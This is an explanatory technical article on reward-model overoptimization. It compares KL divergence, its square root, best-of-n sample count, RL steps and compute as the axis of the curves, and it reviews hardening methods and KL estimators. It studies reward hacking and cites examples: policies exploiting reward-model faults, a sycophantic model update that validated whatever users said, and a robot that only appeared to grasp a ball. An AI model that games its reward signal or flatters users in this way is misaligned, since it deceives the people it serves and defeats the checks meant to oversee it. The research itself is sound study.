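# Choosing the horizontal axis for reward-model overoptimization curves

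## Reward models, gold scores and overoptimization curves

Developers can train a language model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model has learned to score quality, but past some point in this training, the responses get worse while the scores keep rising. This is called reward model overoptimization. Researchers plot it as a curve, with true quality on the vertical axis and some measure of how far optimization has gone on the horizontal axis. The curve rises to a peak and often falls after it.

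Several research groups have tried to build reward models that are harder to exploit, and they use these curves to check whether they succeeded. The choice of horizontal axis can change the apparent result. Suppose a team trains one copy of a language model against an ordinary reward model and another against a hardened one. With the ordinary reward model, quality peaks at 1.0 after 1,000 training updates and falls to 0.6 by 2,000. With the hardened one, quality peaks at the same 1.0, but only after 3,000 updates. On a plot against updates, hardening looks like a clear success, because at update 2,000 the second copy is still improving while the first is well into decline. But if the second copy simply moved away from its starting point at a third of the speed, the two curves coincide on a plot against distance from the starting point, and hardening appears only to have delayed the decline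 without raising the best quality within reach.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of such picks make up the training data. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

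$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $R$ is the score. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over the choices annotators made.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. That makes the zero point arbitrary, and a score of 3 from one reward model need not mean the same as a 3 from another, so comparing two reward models requires a measure of quality separate from both.

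The comparisons used to train a reward model cover only a small part of what a language model can write, and the scores can be badly wrong elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues searched for such faults in three leading reward models and found a different one in each: high scores for responses that just repeated the prompt, for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and for responses with no punctuation.

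### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve, and the proxy reward is the score they optimize it against. Two optimization methods are common.

Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. The developer draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the initial policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

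Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In each update the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The next update starts from the changed policy. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each individual update small. Developers often add a KL penalty, which replaces the proxy reward with

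$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the KL divergence from the initial policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and $\beta = 0$ removes the restraint.

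Either method can overoptimize. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on held-out ones. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy does improve at the proxy, even on held-out prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and rolled back three days later. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, and the updated model validated nearly anything users told it, even though it had done well on offline benchmarks.

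### The experiment behind the curves

The plots in their present form come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To trace a curve, a researcher must measure true quality at many points and for many reward models, and the differences are small, so each point needs a large number of human judgements. Because this is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth.

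The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following system. The initial policies had already been fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. A policy produced pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the experimenters always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, of 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments, against one proxy at a time, never directly against the gold model, and scored the results with both models.

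"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifts every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. It also rescales the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

One of the paper's sample prompts, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how optimizing a proxy can lower the gold reward. The proxy has 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the winning response is a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner is a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the winner is a pothole, which has higher proxy and gold rewards than the sponge. Rewards for single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears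 only in the average over many prompts.

The expected gold reward would not fall if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that it would instead rise at a fixed fraction of the rate of the proxy reward, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. The decline therefore needs another cause, and their main suspect is that optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Hardening is mostly an attempt to correct this kind of error.

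Later groups have used the same design with different models. The most recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise-then-fall pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

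### What a gold score leaves out

A gold model is itself a learned model of human choices. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that its gold model has 75.2% validation accuracy on human preference data, which it describes as high. That may be high given how often people disagree, but the gold model still disagrees with about a quarter of the human choices. These experiments also can't detect a fault that the gold and proxy models share, because both scores rise together while the responses get worse. Gao and colleagues raise this concern, noting that correlation between reward models might keep the synthetic results from carrying over to real settings.

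They also name a deeper limitation of the synthetic set-up, which is that it has no equivalent of the gap that can exist between human labels and what people actually want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Other omissions are easier to repair. Real annotators agree only about 60 to 75% of the time, while the original gold labels were perfectly consistent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore ran its experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. According to Lambert, Anthropic avoided a separate gold model by splitting its human preference data in half and training a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then optimized against one model and measured with the other. This keeps the labels human, but the two models are likely to make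 many of the same errors because their training data came from one dataset.

A single score can also hide damage that it in a sense measures. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on visual rewards, reports cases where task success rises while a specific kind of failure grows. An experimenter who waits for the gold curve to turn down would miss that failure.

Gold curves can still be useful for comparing two reward models, because the same judge scores both. But "true quality" on the vertical axis always means quality according to that judge.

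### Three ways to read one curve

People take three different quantities from an overoptimization curve, and arguments about hardened reward models often slide from one to another.

1. The peak height is the highest gold reward anywhere on the curve. It answers the question of how good a policy this reward model can produce.
2. The peak location is the point on the horizontal axis where that maximum falls, for example at a KL divergence of 30 nats (nats being the units that come with natural logarithms).
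3. The duration is how long a run goes on before gold reward declines, in updates or in hours.

Location and duration are the same number on a plot against updates, but a plot against KL divergence does not show duration.

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same kind of proxy. The larger policy gained less gold reward between its start and its peak, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy had moved less far in KL after any given number of updates, so it should have needed more updates to reach its peak. A plot against updates would therefore suggest that the larger policy resists overoptimization for longer, even though a plot against KL would show hardly any difference in where the two policies peak.

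The literature on hardening uses all of these readings. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness is to measure how long reward hacking takes to appear, which is a duration. Aouad and colleagues take the highest gold reward over a grid of n, which is a height. Coste and colleagues often report the gold reward at the end of a fixed budget, which is none of the three. A policy's final gold reward can be high because its peak was high or because its decline had not yet begun.

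Duration has some practical value. A developer who cannot measure gold reward has to guess when to stop optimizing, and a bad guess loses less gold reward when the decline is slower. This benefit is separate from getting a better policy, and only the height of the curve's peak shows whether a better policy was available.

### What hardening changes

*PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward model training, sorts the remedies for overoptimization into two groups. One constrains the policy, as the KL penalty does. The other, hardening, makes the reward model itself more robust, and three techniques for doing this are common.

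In adversarial training, the developer searches for the reward model's mistakes and trains it on them. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these to the training data as the rejected responses in comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat. After two rounds, their attack no longer works.

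Ensembling combines several reward models in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues train five on the same data with different random seeds. Taking the mean score is weak protection in principle, because one member that badly overrates a response still raises the mean. Their two stronger rules use either the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the members.

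Both of those rules are pessimistic, because by design they give doubtful responses low scores. A single reward model can be pessimistic too. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one against best-of-n. At each step they find the responses that the current reward model would select and lower their scores relative to ordinary responses. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model fitted to the human comparisons. Without this term, the model could become so pessimistic that it gave low scores to good responses as well as bad ones.

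All three techniques change the size and spread of the scores as well as their accuracy. In reinforcement learning, this can change how fast the policy moves, independently of where it ends up, and the candidate horizontal axes reflect that speed differently.

### The five axes

- KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the optimized policy's probabilities to the initial policy's, over responses from the optimized policy, and it measures how far the policy has moved, whatever the number of updates.
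- Distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues wrote their fitted formulas for gold reward in terms of it.
- The best-of-n sample count is the number of responses the developer draws for each prompt, and a standard formula, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound, converts it into KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning steps count updates to the policy, so the same step number can mean very different amounts of movement under different learning rates, KL penalties or reward models.
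- Compute counts processor time or arithmetic operations and can include the price of hardening itself, which in the work of Bukharin and colleagues raised the total from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

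## KL divergence and its square root as the axis

For a single prompt $x$, the KL divergence from the initial policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A point on a plot normally shows the mean of this quantity over a set of prompts. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A policy with a KL of 10 nats from the initial policy can be very selective. Suppose the optimized policy behaves like the initial one, except that it never gives a response that fails some test. If a share $p$ of the initial policy's responses pass, each passing response becomes $1/p$ times as likely. The log-ratio is then $\log(1/p)$ for every response the optimized policy gives, so the KL is also $\log(1/p)$. At 10 nats, only about one in 22,000 of the initial policy's responses would pass. Real policies shift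 probability less abruptly than this.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Suppose the optimized policy samples from the initial policy but keeps only the responses that pass a test, and half of them pass. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial policy is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the initial policy sometimes gives responses that the optimized policy never gives. Overoptimization curves normally use the first direction, which averages the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the optimized policy's responses. This suits the purpose because the reward model has to score those responses, and the log-ratio is large for the ones that the initial policy would rarely have produced.

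### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a language model, because it runs over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways of estimating it. The simplest is to draw $M$ responses from the optimized policy and average their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of a single log-ratio divided by $\sqrt{M}$. A log-ratio is negative when the policy has become less likely to give that response, so with few samples the estimate can be negative, although the true KL never is.

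The noise depends on how much the log-ratios vary. If they follow a normal distribution, as they do in the Gaussian example further on, their variance is twice the KL. With 256 responses, the estimate of a true KL of 10 nats then has a standard error of 0.28, only about 3% of the KL. For a true KL of 0.1 nats, the standard error is 0.028, more than a quarter of the KL. At 0.01 nats, it is nearly as large as the KL, and about one estimate in eight would be negative. Real log-ratios are probably noisier than this because prompts and response lengths vary, but the relative noise should still be worst near the start of a run, when the KL is small.

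Researchers have several ways to reduce the variance of a KL estimate. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) describes one he had used in code, averaging half the squared log-ratio. This has low variance but is biased. In the Gaussian example, the bias is half the square of the KL, so the estimator gives an average of 0.105 when the true KL is 0.1 and 60 when it is 10. It is fine for small divergences but useless for whole responses once the policy is far from its starting point.

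His unbiased alternative uses the inverse ratio $r = \pi_{\text{init}}(y)/\pi(y)$ and averages $r - 1 - \log r$, which is never negative. The added term $r - 1$ averages to zero, provided that the optimized policy gives some probability to everything the initial policy could write. Many training libraries use this version. Amini and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to have lower variance than the simple average, and in their experiments its variance could grow without bound. This happens because $r$ becomes enormous on the occasional response that was far more likely under the initial policy than under the optimized one. In the Gaussian example at 10 nats, the standard deviation of $r$ is about 22,000.

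Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses information the simple average discards. A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. At each position, the two models give complete probability distributions over the next token, so the estimator can use the exact KL between those distributions instead of the log-ratio of the sampled token. Summing these exact values along each sampled response gives an estimate that is still unbiased, never has higher variance than the simple average, and needs no extra computation. In tests on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of all the methods they compared.

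All of these estimators need responses sampled from the policy whose KL is being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens from that policy. On other tokens it is still nonnegative, but it doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. If a team saved one batch of responses and scored every later checkpoint on it, the horizontal axis would look smooth and plausible but would not measure KL.

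### Per response or per token

Since the log-ratios of tokens add up, the KL of a response grows with its length. A policy that differs from the initial one by 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 400. Software can report either the sum over tokens or the mean, and plots sometimes label either one "KL".

The choice between KL per token and KL per response may not matter much for a single run, but it matters for comparing reward models, because many hardening methods discourage padding. For example, an ordinary reward model might lead the policy to write 400-token responses, while a hardened one holds them to 200. If both policies have moved by 0.05 nats per token and both have a gold reward of 1.0, they sit at the same point on a plot against KL per token. On a plot against KL per response, the hardened model appears to reach the same gold reward at half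 the KL. Both plots are correct, but the second includes the effect of length, and a reader who doesn't know the lengths can't tell how much of the gap comes from that.

In this section, KL means KL per response unless the text says otherwise. The theory applies to KL per response because gold reward is also defined for a whole response. The standard best-of-n formula also applies to KL per response.

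### Why take the square root

Imagine that responses differ only in one number, which under the initial policy follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Optimization shifts the mean to $m$ and leaves the variance alone. The log-ratio at a value $z$ is then $mz - m^2/2$. Under the shifted distribution $z$ averages $m$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = m^2 - \frac{m^2}{2} = \frac{m^2}{2}$$

Doubling the shift $m$ quadruples the KL. The square root of the KL, $d = m/\sqrt{2}$, is proportional to the shift, as one would want from a distance.

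Small changes to any policy follow the same rule. A slightly changed policy can be written as $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,(1 + \varepsilon h(y))$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $h$ is positive for responses that gain probability and negative for those that lose it. The gains and losses must cancel, so $h$ averages to zero under the initial policy. This removes the first-order term from the KL, leaving approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$ times the average of $h^2$. The change in expected reward is $\varepsilon$ times the average of $h$ multiplied by the reward. Both this change and $d$ are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so near the start gold reward is a straight line when plotted against $d$, while the curve against KL starts out vertical.

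Taking the square root also makes the noise more uniform along the axis. In the Gaussian example, the standard error of $d$ is about $1/\sqrt{2M}$ except very close to the initial policy. With $M = 256$ responses, that is about 0.044, so the same horizontal error bar works for most of the plot.

Calling $d$ a distance is still a simplification, because it is asymmetric, like KL. How shifts add up in $d$ also depends on their direction. Adding a second, equal shift doubles $d$ if it is in the same feature, but if it is in an independent feature it doubles the KL and so multiplies $d$ by only 1.41, as with the two legs of a right triangle.

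### A ceiling on gold reward at a given KL

Aouad and colleagues prove that the square root of KL also limits how much gold reward a policy can gain within a KL budget $K$. They assume that the gold rewards of candidate responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume a "reward-blind" initial policy, which picks among the responses suited to a prompt without any information about gold reward, so its expected gold reward is $\mu$. The optimized policy may use the preference data in any way, provided its average KL from the initial policy is at most $K$.

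1. Consider everything random in the model: the gold rewards, the comparison data, the prompt and the chosen response. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of all this under the optimized policy and $P_0$ the joint distribution under the initial one. Only the choice of response differs, so the KL from $P_0$ to $P$ equals the average KL between the policies, which is at most $K$.
2. For any function $f$ of these quantities, $\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^f]$. To see why, reweight $P_0$ by $e^f$, rescale it so that the probabilities sum to 1, and write out the KL of $P$ from the result. It cannot be negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.
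3. Choose $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the initial policy $R$ is an ordinary normal draw, so $\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^f] = t^2\sigma^2/2$.
4. Write $\Delta$ for the expected gain in gold reward. The inequality becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where both terms equal $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

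The result is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$$

At a KL of 10 nats, no policy can gain more than about 4.5 standard deviations of gold reward, and doubling that limit takes 40 nats. On a plot against $d$, the limit is a straight line through the origin. The Gaussian shift reaches it exactly. If the shifted number is gold reward itself, in units of $\sigma$, then the gain is $m\sigma$ and the KL is $m^2/2$. Only step 3 uses the normality assumption, so the limit also holds for any other gold reward distribution that satisfies the inequality in that step.

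The same theorem gives a second upper bound on the gain, set by the amount of comparison data. With $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can at best find the top response among the relevant ones. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

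The data ceiling holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward model. In this theoretical model, hardening with the same comparisons can therefore bring the peak gold reward closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial training, because adversarial training adds comparisons and picks them for the responses that the reward model gets wrong, while the proof assumes that the pairs were picked without knowledge of the rewards.

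Neither ceiling explains why gold reward falls. Aouad and colleagues construct an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the data, to show that their bounds are close to tight. A policy that optimizes this proxy has the same average proxy and gold reward, so a larger budget never lowers gold reward, and the curve flattens without turning down. A decline is therefore a sign that the same data could have produced a better proxy. It also follows that hardening could, in principle, remove the decline entirely and leave the peak almost where it was.

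The experiments in the same paper test the data ceiling more than the KL ceiling. For a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But a curve in plain $\log M$ explains 99.0%, so these data barely distinguish the predicted form from its closest alternative. One of the paper's two optimization methods also avoids the problem of estimating KL. It reweights 8,192 stored responses per prompt, so the policy's KL relative to equal weights can be computed exactly as a sum. However, this KL cannot exceed $\log 8192$, or 9.0 nats, which limits the range of the axis.

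### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues arrived at their formulas for gold reward by trying out different forms on their data. For best-of-n they fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, with separate values for each method and each reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. $\beta$ falls smoothly as reward models get larger, which they interpret as growing robustness.

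The formulas give the peak directly. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

By the calculus above, the maximum is located at $\alpha/2\beta$, and the predicted gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. One caption in the paper instead gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the predicted maximum score. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ changes with the size of the reward model, so ranking reward models by the location of the maximum may not give the same order as ranking them by its height.

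For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and substituting that back into the formula leaves $\alpha - \beta \log d^* = \beta$. Hence

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The exponential makes the peak's location very sensitive to $\beta$. With made-up coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79. Reducing $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.36, moves the peak to 35 nats and raises its gold reward to 2.13. The KL at the peak increases by about 74% but the gold reward by only 19%, so judging the improvement by the peak's location would greatly overstate it.

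This is roughly the pattern that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models under reinforcement learning, where one value of $\alpha$ served for all sizes and only $\beta$ changed. Hardening may not work the same way. Suppose it only stretches the curve horizontally by a factor $c$. For best-of-n, the fitted $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha/c$ and $\beta$ becomes $\beta/c^2$, so the peak gold reward, $\alpha^2/4\beta$, is unchanged. With $c = 2$, for example, $\beta$ falls to a quarter of its old value, but the peak is just as high. In the reinforcement learning form, $\beta$ falls to $\beta/c$ and $d^*$ grows to $cd^*$, so their product, which is the peak gold reward, is also unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ alone is therefore no evidence of a better peak, because the height depends on both coefficients.

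Gao and colleagues also used their formula to analyze iterated training, in which developers collect fresh human comparisons and train a new reward model between rounds. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that distances $d$ add up. With $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, the total becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

This is $k$ copies of the original curve laid end to end, so the peak is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. That would be a real and very large gain, but it depends entirely on the two assumptions. According to the paper, the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

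### How far to trust the fits

The reinforcement learning formula fails at the origin. Its slope contains $-\beta\log d$, which grows without limit as $d$ shrinks to zero, so the curve starts out vertical even on the square-root axis. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably doesn't hold there. Near the origin, the formula also exceeds the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues, which has a finite slope. With the made-up coefficients above and normal gold rewards of unit variance, this happens at any KL below about 0.13 nats. At the peak, the formula gives 1.79, far below the ceiling of 6.3, so the flaw only affects a region that few people care about.

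Gao and colleagues tried to fix the infinite slope at the origin. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ makes the slope finite, but this form predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse. A power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^\gamma)$, also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of $\gamma$, for which the power law closely resembles the logarithmic form.

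The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That extension is a factor of 60 in samples, but only 1.7 in KL and 1.3 in $d$, so how impressive the result is depends on the axis. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients on the low-KL part of each run and checked them against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the form. Neither formula fit the proxy reward well. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, but the fits consistently underestimated it at high KL.

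Researchers have since applied the reinforcement learning form to direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three of these methods, at seven strengths of regularization, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Instead of gold reward, they measured win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy's summaries won with GPT-4 as judge. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and the form fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

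However, a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the logarithmic formula, so most of the improvement must come from taking the square root, and the evidence for the logarithm is weak in this setting. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of an approximate KL in the opposite direction. Those curves rose and fell in a similar way, so the shape doesn't depend on the usual choice of direction.

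*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* draws the same type of plot for newer models and compares DPO with a variant that reweights the training pairs. Under weak regularization, training with the variant settles at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, which the paper likens to early stopping. The variant also had the best average win rates, so it does more than keep $d$ small. But the run provides no measurements beyond 5.5, so if its curve shows no decline, that reflects where the run stopped.

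### What the square root changes

Replacing KL with its square root, $d$, changes the checkpoints' horizontal positions but not their order or their gold rewards. The highest measured gold reward therefore has the same value and occurs at the same checkpoint on both plots. The difference in peak gold reward between two reward models is also the same on both.

Plotting against $d$ instead of KL changes the spacing along the axis. If the axis runs to 100 nats, the first nat takes up 1% of the width on a KL plot and 10% on a plot against $d$, while the stretch from 25 to 100 nats shrinks from three quarters of the width to half. The rise therefore takes up more of the plot and the decline less, so a decline that looks long and gentle against KL looks shorter and steeper against $d$. How gracefully a reward model appears to fail depends partly on which axis is used.

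A fitted peak, unlike a measured one, can depend on the axis. Suppose a team measures gold rewards of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4 at 4, 9 and 16 nats and then stops. A quadratic in $d$ and a quadratic in KL both fit the three points exactly, but the first puts the peak at 25 nats with a height of 2.50, and the second puts it at 17 nats with a height of 2.40. If a rival reward model had a measured peak of 2.45, the team's model would rank above it using the fit in $d$ and below it using the fit in KL. The ranking can change only because the team stopped before the peak. In a complete sweep, the measured points show where the peak is and how high it is, so the choice of fit matters much less.

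### What KL leaves out

KL responds to any change in the policy, whether or not the change affects reward. Suppose the initial policy opens its replies in 20 equally likely ways, and the optimized policy always uses one of them, which is no better or worse than the others. This alone adds $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. If the rest of the change amounts to 6 nats, the policy is plotted at 9 nats. Such drift stretches the curve to the right without changing its height, and it can differ between two reward models for reasons unrelated to how well they resist exploitation. For instance, a noisier reward signal might produce more drift. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found clean trends in KL for a fixed optimization method, but concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

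They also describe the opposite failure, in which a small, targeted change alters behavior substantially while adding little KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a formula for this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a policy matches the initial one except that it gives one particular response in a small share $s$ of cases, and the initial policy gives that response with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL is about $s\log(s/q)$. For a response that had a log-probability of −20 under the initial policy and now appears once in a hundred replies, the KL is about 0.15 nats. Users might well notice a bizarre reply that common, even though the policy has hardly moved along the horizontal axis.

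How much a policy can overoptimize at a small KL depends on the extremes of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of rewards above one million to 1 in 100,000 increases the average by at least 10, with a KL of only about 0.0003 nats. If the extreme rewards come from the proxy's errors, gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A KL axis would be nearly useless in this case, because policies with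 very different proxy rewards would all appear at its left edge.

With light tails this cannot happen, and a small KL guarantees a small change in average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random token sequences, and also tested the larger one on text from a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests and ambiguous for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats, and the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Two reward models are a small sample, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and reinforcement learning may never find them.

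## The number of best-of-n samples as the axis

After reinforcement learning, a team has to estimate a policy's KL from samples. With best-of-n, the team can usually calculate KL from n alone, and the result is the same for every reward model. This makes n a good axis for comparing an ordinary reward model with a hardened one, but only over a limited range.

### From sample count to KL

The derivation uses only how a reward model ranks responses. For a fixed prompt, let $v$ be the share of the initial policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Suppose for now that no two responses tie and that the initial policy never gives the same response twice. Then $v$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random response.

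1. The winner of n draws lies at or below $v$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $v^n$.
2. Differentiating gives the winner's density, $nv^{n-1}$. The density under the initial policy is 1, so $nv^{n-1}$ is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response at $v$. With n = 10, the very best response becomes ten times as likely, and a median response about fifty times less likely.
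3. KL is the average log-ratio over winners, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log v]$.
4. For a winner, $-\log v$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-nt}$. It therefore has an exponential distribution with mean $1/n$, and $\mathbb{E}[\log v] = -1/n$.

Hence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
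| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

For large n, KL is about $\log n - 1$, so each tenfold increase in n adds 2.3 nats. A logarithmic axis in n therefore looks much like a KL axis. A linear axis running to 60,000 would squeeze the first 1,000 samples, which account for 59% of the KL, into less than 2% of its width.

The axis is coarse at its left end because n can't take values between 1 and 2. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) point out that n controls KL only coarsely, and they study a softened version of best-of-n that adds temperature as a second control.

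### Repeated responses and tied scores

Many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, have treated the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n gives the better response almost every time, and the KL approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

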